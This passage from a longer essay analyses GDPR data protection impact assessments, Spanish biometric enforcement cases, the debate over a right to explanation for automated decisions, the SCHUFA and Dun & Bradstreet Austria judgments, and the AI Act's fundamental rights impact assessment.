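In 2023 FC Barcelona asked its roughly 143,000 members to update their details in a digital census. The club used face recognition to verify members and offered voice recognition too, as datenschutz-notizen's *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona* explains. More than 112,000 members had their faces checked and more than 72,000 created voice profiles, according to VinciWorks' *GDPR lessons from the €500k fine against FC Barcelona*. Some members complained that the face check had seemed compulsory and that the club had not clearly told them they could update their details in person.

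FC Barcelona had done an impact assessment and rated 14 of 17 risks as low, Rijo reports. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, found that the assessment did not meet Article 35's requirements and fined the club €500,000. PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment* calls the decision one of the most detailed public rulings in Spain on what makes an impact assessment deficient. The AEPD did not fine the club over a separate allegation that it had broken the rules on sensitive data.

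An assessment that rates most risks as low is not necessarily wrong, but the case shows that a controller's own ratings are not final. It also shows that a regulator can punish a poor assessment without penalising the use of the data. Checking afterwards has limits, however, because more than three quarters of the members had already had their faces scanned by the time the authority imposed the fine.

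The AEPD went much further against Aena, which runs Spain's airports. In November 2025 it fined the company €10,043,002 over a face recognition system for passengers. The law firm CMS reports that Aena's DPIA did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate, and that the authority suspended the processing until Aena produced a proper DPIA. Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2962* ranks the fine as the largest of 1,071 in Spain.

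PPC Land's *Spain's Aena receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* reports that Aena had consulted the authority beforehand, though its headline figure conflicts with the amount given by CMS and Enforcement Tracker. The facial recognition system operated at various airports between 2019 and 2024, and the case began in March 2023 with a complaint from a passenger and Fundación Éticas Data Society, an advocacy group. Consultation therefore neither protected Aena nor stopped the project before outsiders complained. This case and the Barcelona one support Kaminski's view that the GDPR's system of governance needs individuals and civil society groups to activate it.

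Not every controller accepts the AEPD's approach. LaLiga, the Spanish football league, went to court over a €1 million fine for introducing biometric checks at stadiums without a DPIA (Biometric Update, *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics*).

All three cases come from one country and involve one type of technology, so they are weak evidence about enforcement elsewhere. They may also be unusually easy to detect, because people notice when a camera scans their face, while the lender's applicants see only a web form and a refusal.

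### What nobody counts

Nobody appears to have published EU-wide figures for 2025 or 2026 on how many DPIAs controllers complete, how good they are, how many become public or how often controllers consult a regulator under Article 36. The EDPB's template would make DPIAs easier to compare, but only for people who have access to them.

This distorts the evidence in both directions. Fines make bad assessments public, while a company that drops a harmful project after a good assessment has no reason to announce it. Thousands of worthless assessments may also sit unnoticed in company files because nobody has complained. Regulators could check the quality of DPIAs by requesting a random sample each year and publishing their findings without revealing trade secrets. Until someone does this, there is too little evidence to conclude either that the collaborative model works or that it is mostly paperwork.

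### Procedure, courts and private judges

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone objects that data protection law works mainly through procedure, which encourages companies to complete checklists. He thinks it protects people too little and regulates too much. He prefers substantive prohibitions, combined with liability when companies cause harm. In *Data Protection*, a review of Cofone's book, Kaminski (2024) agreed with much of this but replied that who interprets and enforces the rules matters at least as much.

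Her main example is the Court of Justice of the European Union. It has repeatedly strengthened data protection law because it can draw on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. When an individual sues, a court with a human rights mandate can clarify what a vague duty requires, as happened after the hack of the Bulgarian tax agency. Lawsuits can also expose problems when regulators have become too close to the companies they supervise. Kaminski contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which bans some practices but gives individuals no right to sue and leaves many core requirements to standards organisations.

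Yeung and Bygrave read the GDPR as a hybrid that is only partly collaborative. In their view, unjustified interference with a fundamental right is a serious wrong, however carefully a company has scored the risk. Kaminski has not answered them directly, but she could accept most of this, since she too describes a mixed system. She would presumably respond to concerns about box-ticking by saying that outsiders must be able to see the assessment. That would help with a company that conceals what it knows, but less with one that lacks the skill to assess its risks.

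Moniz (2026), in *DPIAs' role in fundamental rights governance*, raises the more basic problem that controllers must settle conflicts between fundamental rights, because a DPIA has to assess necessity and proportionality. Moniz describes controllers as quasi-judicial actors and sees a shift from public oversight to private governance. The lender, for instance, must decide whether its interest in avoiding bad loans justifies examining an applicant's shopping habits. The lender benefits if the answer is yes and can keep its reasons in a file, whereas a judge would have no stake, would hear both sides and would normally give reasons in public.

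In *DPIAs' role in fundamental rights governance*, Moniz would keep the DPIA but recommends standardised guidelines, more transparency, serious engagement with stakeholders and more resources for supervisory authorities. Common guidelines should make controllers' judgments more consistent, but they would also make the DPIA less reflexive by leaving each controller less to decide.

Kaminski would probably welcome the proposals on transparency and stakeholders, which are close to her own. Her 2024 essay suggests a reply to the charge that companies are acting as judges, which is that they do not have the last word because the people affected can go to court. But an applicant can do that only if she suspects that the lender has wronged her, and the lender does not have to publish the document most likely to show this.

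## Impact assessments and explanations for automated decisions

An applicant who wants to challenge a lender's refusal first has to find out how the lender reached its decision. The GDPR gives her some rights to that information, and the most useful depend on whether the lender made an automated decision under Article 22.

### When software may decide alone

Article 22 covers decisions that a controller bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the controller needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

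The online lender would probably rely on the contract exception. It would have to show that it needs fully automated decisions in order to lend, which is easier to show if it receives 50,000 applications a month than if it receives 50.

A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must also take "suitable measures" to protect people's rights. At a minimum, the applicant must be able to give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Under guidelines that Europe's regulators revised in 2018, that person must have the authority and ability to change the result, so an employee who only reads the score back to her would not be enough.

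Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to tell applicants that it uses automated decisions, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. It must do so when it collects their data, before the software has scored them, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15 lets an applicant ask for the same information, including after a refusal. For years lawyers disagreed about whether the lender then had to explain the decision in her own case.

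### The dispute over a right to explanation

None of these articles contains the word "explanation", but recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) predicted that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation. The short paper received a lot of press attention. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) flatly denied that the GDPR contained a legally binding right to explanation. In the same year, Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued for a right to "legibility", meaning that the person affected should be able to understand the system.

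The 2017 paper on counterfactual explanations also proposed a way to explain decisions without revealing how the software works. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different to change the result. For example, the lender could tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if her records had shown no unpaid debt. She could then act on this information.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, doubted that explanations would help much even if a right to them existed. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives people little control. Most applicants have neither the time nor the expertise to make much use of an explanation of a statistical model. Edwards and Veale compared this to the familiar problem of "meaningless consent", and noted that transparency rights in finance and credit had not necessarily led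 to fair results or effective remedies.

Edwards and Veale also listed the legal obstacles. Companies could invoke trade secrets, and the strongest wording was in a recital. The rights applied only to "solely" automated decisions with serious effects, and people often could not tell when software was making a decision about them. They also noted that data protection gives rights to individuals, whereas algorithms typically cause harm through the way they classify groups.

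Edwards and Veale therefore put more hope in impact assessments, data protection by design and certification, and wanted regulators and civil society groups to be able to examine whole systems. But their later article *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out that data protection impact assessments are meant to help the people who build and regulate systems, so they cannot replace explanations to the people affected.

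### A DPIA that produces explanations

Kaminski and Malgieri tried to close this gap in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*. They argue that the debate about a right to explanation had become too narrow, and that the DPIA links the GDPR's individual rights to its governance of whole systems. A controller already has to study its system for the DPIA, and Kaminski and Malgieri want it to use that work deliberately to produce "multi-layered explanations" for people outside the company.

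The summary of their conference paper, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, lists the layers of explanation: general information about the algorithm, explanations of how it affects groups, and a legal justification of individual decisions. The table applies these layers to the lender, using invented details.

| Layer | What the lender would examine in its DPIA | What the refused applicant would learn |
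|---|---|---|
| The system | The purpose of the score, the data it uses and how often it is wrong | The software refuses everyone below a cut-off. It uses income, debts and shopping habits, and about one in ten of the people it refuses would have repaid. |
| Groups | Refusal rates in different districts, and the reasons for any gap | The lender refuses people in her district twice as often as people elsewhere. It has removed postcodes from the score, but shopping habits still produce much of the gap. |
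| The single decision | Which data can decide a case, and whether the lender may use them that way | An unpaid debt on her record put her below the cut-off, and she would have passed without it. The lender also gives its legal reasons for relying on debt records. |

If the applicant paid off that debt years ago, the third layer gives her what she needs to contest the refusal. Her neighbour, whose records are all correct, would get little from an explanation of his own case. He needs the second layer to see that he may have a complaint about discrimination.

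The third layer also requires more than a counterfactual. Knowing that she would have passed without the debt does not tell the applicant why the lender was entitled to count it. Kaminski had argued in *Binary Governance* that people are owed decisions that are based on legitimate grounds as well as accurate, and a legal justification would let them test those grounds.

### The DPIA as a "suitable safeguard"

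Kaminski and Malgieri also make the legal argument that the DPIA is itself one of the "suitable" safeguards that Article 22 requires. Article 22(3) leaves room for this reading because it requires "at least" human intervention and the right to contest, so other safeguards can count too.

If the DPIA is also a safeguard under Article 22, a poor one could breach a data subject's rights as well as Article 35, which would raise the maximum fine from 2% to 4% of turnover. An applicant refused credit could also argue that the decision was unlawful because the lender had never properly assessed its system, whereas at present a poor DPIA is mostly a matter between the lender and the regulator.

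### The model assessment and its weaknesses

Kaminski and Malgieri end with suggestions for a "Model Algorithmic Impact Assessment", a version of the DPIA for automated decisions. They say the assessment connects a company's internal rules of thumb and its plans for reducing risk to the rights of people outside it. They describe explanation as a circular process rather than a single statement.

The lender might assess the score, find the gap between districts and reduce it as far as it can. It would then use its findings to write the general and group explanations, and prepare to explain individual refusals. If many applicants used those explanations to show that old debts remained on their records, the lender would learn that one of its safeguards was failing. It would then correct the records, revise the assessment and change what it tells later applicants. The model would give the lender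 another source of evidence for the DPIA reviews it already has a duty to carry out.

The article accepts that the DPIA has shortcomings. A reader's tweet about the article, collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, quotes a passage that calls the DPIA "a form of monitored self-regulation" and contrasts it with the impact assessments that legal scholars had proposed. The GDPR requires neither public input nor public disclosure, although the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, suggested both as best practices in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017).

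This weakness matters most for the second layer. The lender has a commercial reason to explain a single refusal clearly, since that may prevent a complaint. It has no such reason to tell everyone in a district that it refuses them twice as often, because some of them may sue. Kaminski and Malgieri call on controllers to produce these explanations, but a controller can generally withhold the group findings.

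### SCHUFA: the score can be the decision

The courts have since settled part of the dispute. The first major judgment was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

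If that was right, nobody owed OQ an explanation of the score, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application.

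The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company that makes automated decisions covered by the article without a valid exception breaks the law, whether or not anyone complains. The article's wording, which gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, could instead mean that a company may go ahead until someone objects.

One passage in the CJEU's judgment gives Kaminski and Malgieri some support. The court held that national law authorising automated decisions must provide for human intervention and the right to contest, and also for sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. These last safeguards apply to a whole system, and a company would normally plan them in a DPIA. But the online lender relies on a contract rather than on such a law. The court also took its list of safeguards from recital 71 and did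 not say that an impact assessment is itself a safeguard.

SCHUFA leaves some uncertainty about what "strongly" means. A bank that follows the score in nearly every case is clearly covered. The answer is less clear if the bank departs from the score in a fifth of cases, or if its staff depart from it only for wealthy customers.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that its method gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information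 it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

CK then tried to enforce the judgment. The City of Vienna refused, because it thought the company had already told her enough. The court hearing her appeal appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

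In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in their case. The court used recital 71 to interpret the article but based the right on the article itself, which is binding. This largely refutes the argument that the right exists only in the preamble.

The controller has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller cannot avoid this duty by saying that its system is too complicated. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, but left that decision to the Austrian court. This is very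 close to a counterfactual explanation, so counterfactual explanations may now be a way to satisfy the right to an explanation, although the paper they come from denied that this right existed.

The judges also addressed the contradiction in CK's case, ruling that the company had to explain any difference between the result of its actual profiling and the one it had reported to her.

The CJEU ruled that companies cannot automatically refuse access by invoking trade secrets. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

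### Court-made rules and self-assessment

The two judgments removed or reduced several of the obstacles that Edwards and Veale listed in 2017. Companies can no longer refuse an explanation by relying on trade secrets alone, the right to an explanation has a binding source, and a credit agency cannot avoid Article 22 merely because a bank makes the final decision. People may still not know that software was used to assess them, and may not understand the explanation they get.

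The standard for explaining individual decisions now comes mainly from the courts. The lender can choose the wording and method of its explanation, but it cannot conclude in its DPIA that its model is too complex to explain or that every weighting is confidential. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment does not mention impact assessments.

In practice, though, the lender still writes the first explanation, and most applicants will never challenge it. CK won a final judgment in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what information the company had to give her. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. The quality of ordinary explanations will therefore depend on whether controllers prepare them properly, which they can sensibly do as part of a DPIA. A company that has documented how its score works can also show that its explanation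 matches what the software did, which Dun & Bradstreet Austria apparently could not do.

Self-assessment matters even more for effects on groups, because neither judgment gives an applicant a right to learn how often the lender refuses people like her. She can find out only if the lender volunteers the figures, a regulator demands them or enough applicants compare their answers.

Article 25 might connect the courts' rule to system design. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, asks whether *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* created an enforceable right to explanation. She then examines that right through data protection by design, an approach she could not find in earlier studies. A lender that must be able to explain each refusal should choose an explainable model before it starts lending, because an explanation it tries to reconstruct after a complaint may be wrong.

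### The proposed change to Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would reword Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which a controller may make them. The exceptions would stay the same. Since the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions, this part of the change may affect the law's tone more than its content.

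The change to the contract exception would matter more. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender whose staff could easily read all 50 of its monthly applications might then still use software alone. The proposal's preamble adds that a controller choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

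The Commission's wording would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. It would therefore move some of the protection from before the decision to after it. Fewer companies would have to justify automating, and applicants would rely more on explanations to correct mistakes, which would make the weaknesses of those explanations more serious.

### The AI Act's own impact assessment

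Article 27 of the AI Act adds a second assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some organisations must complete before first using certain high-risk AI systems. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The lender would be covered if its scoring software counts as AI. A private company that uses AI to choose between job applicants generally would not be covered, though it would very probably need a DPIA.

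The lender would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Much of this overlaps with the DPIA. Under Article 27(4), the new assessment complements the DPIA, so the lender does not have to repeat what the DPIA already covers. If the DPIA covered only data security, the lender would still have to do most of the new assessment.

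The assessments also differ in who sees them. The lender must notify the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI products, of the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment. It must send a DPIA to the data protection regulator only if that regulator asks or the residual risk is high. Article 27 does not give refused applicants a right to a copy of the fundamental rights impact assessment.

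Applicants may get more from Article 86 of the AI Act, which creates a separate right to an explanation. As *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) points out, this right also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI system's output. An applicant could therefore ask for an explanation even if the lender's staff had reviewed the score closely enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

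Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026. A separate Digital Omnibus for the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027.
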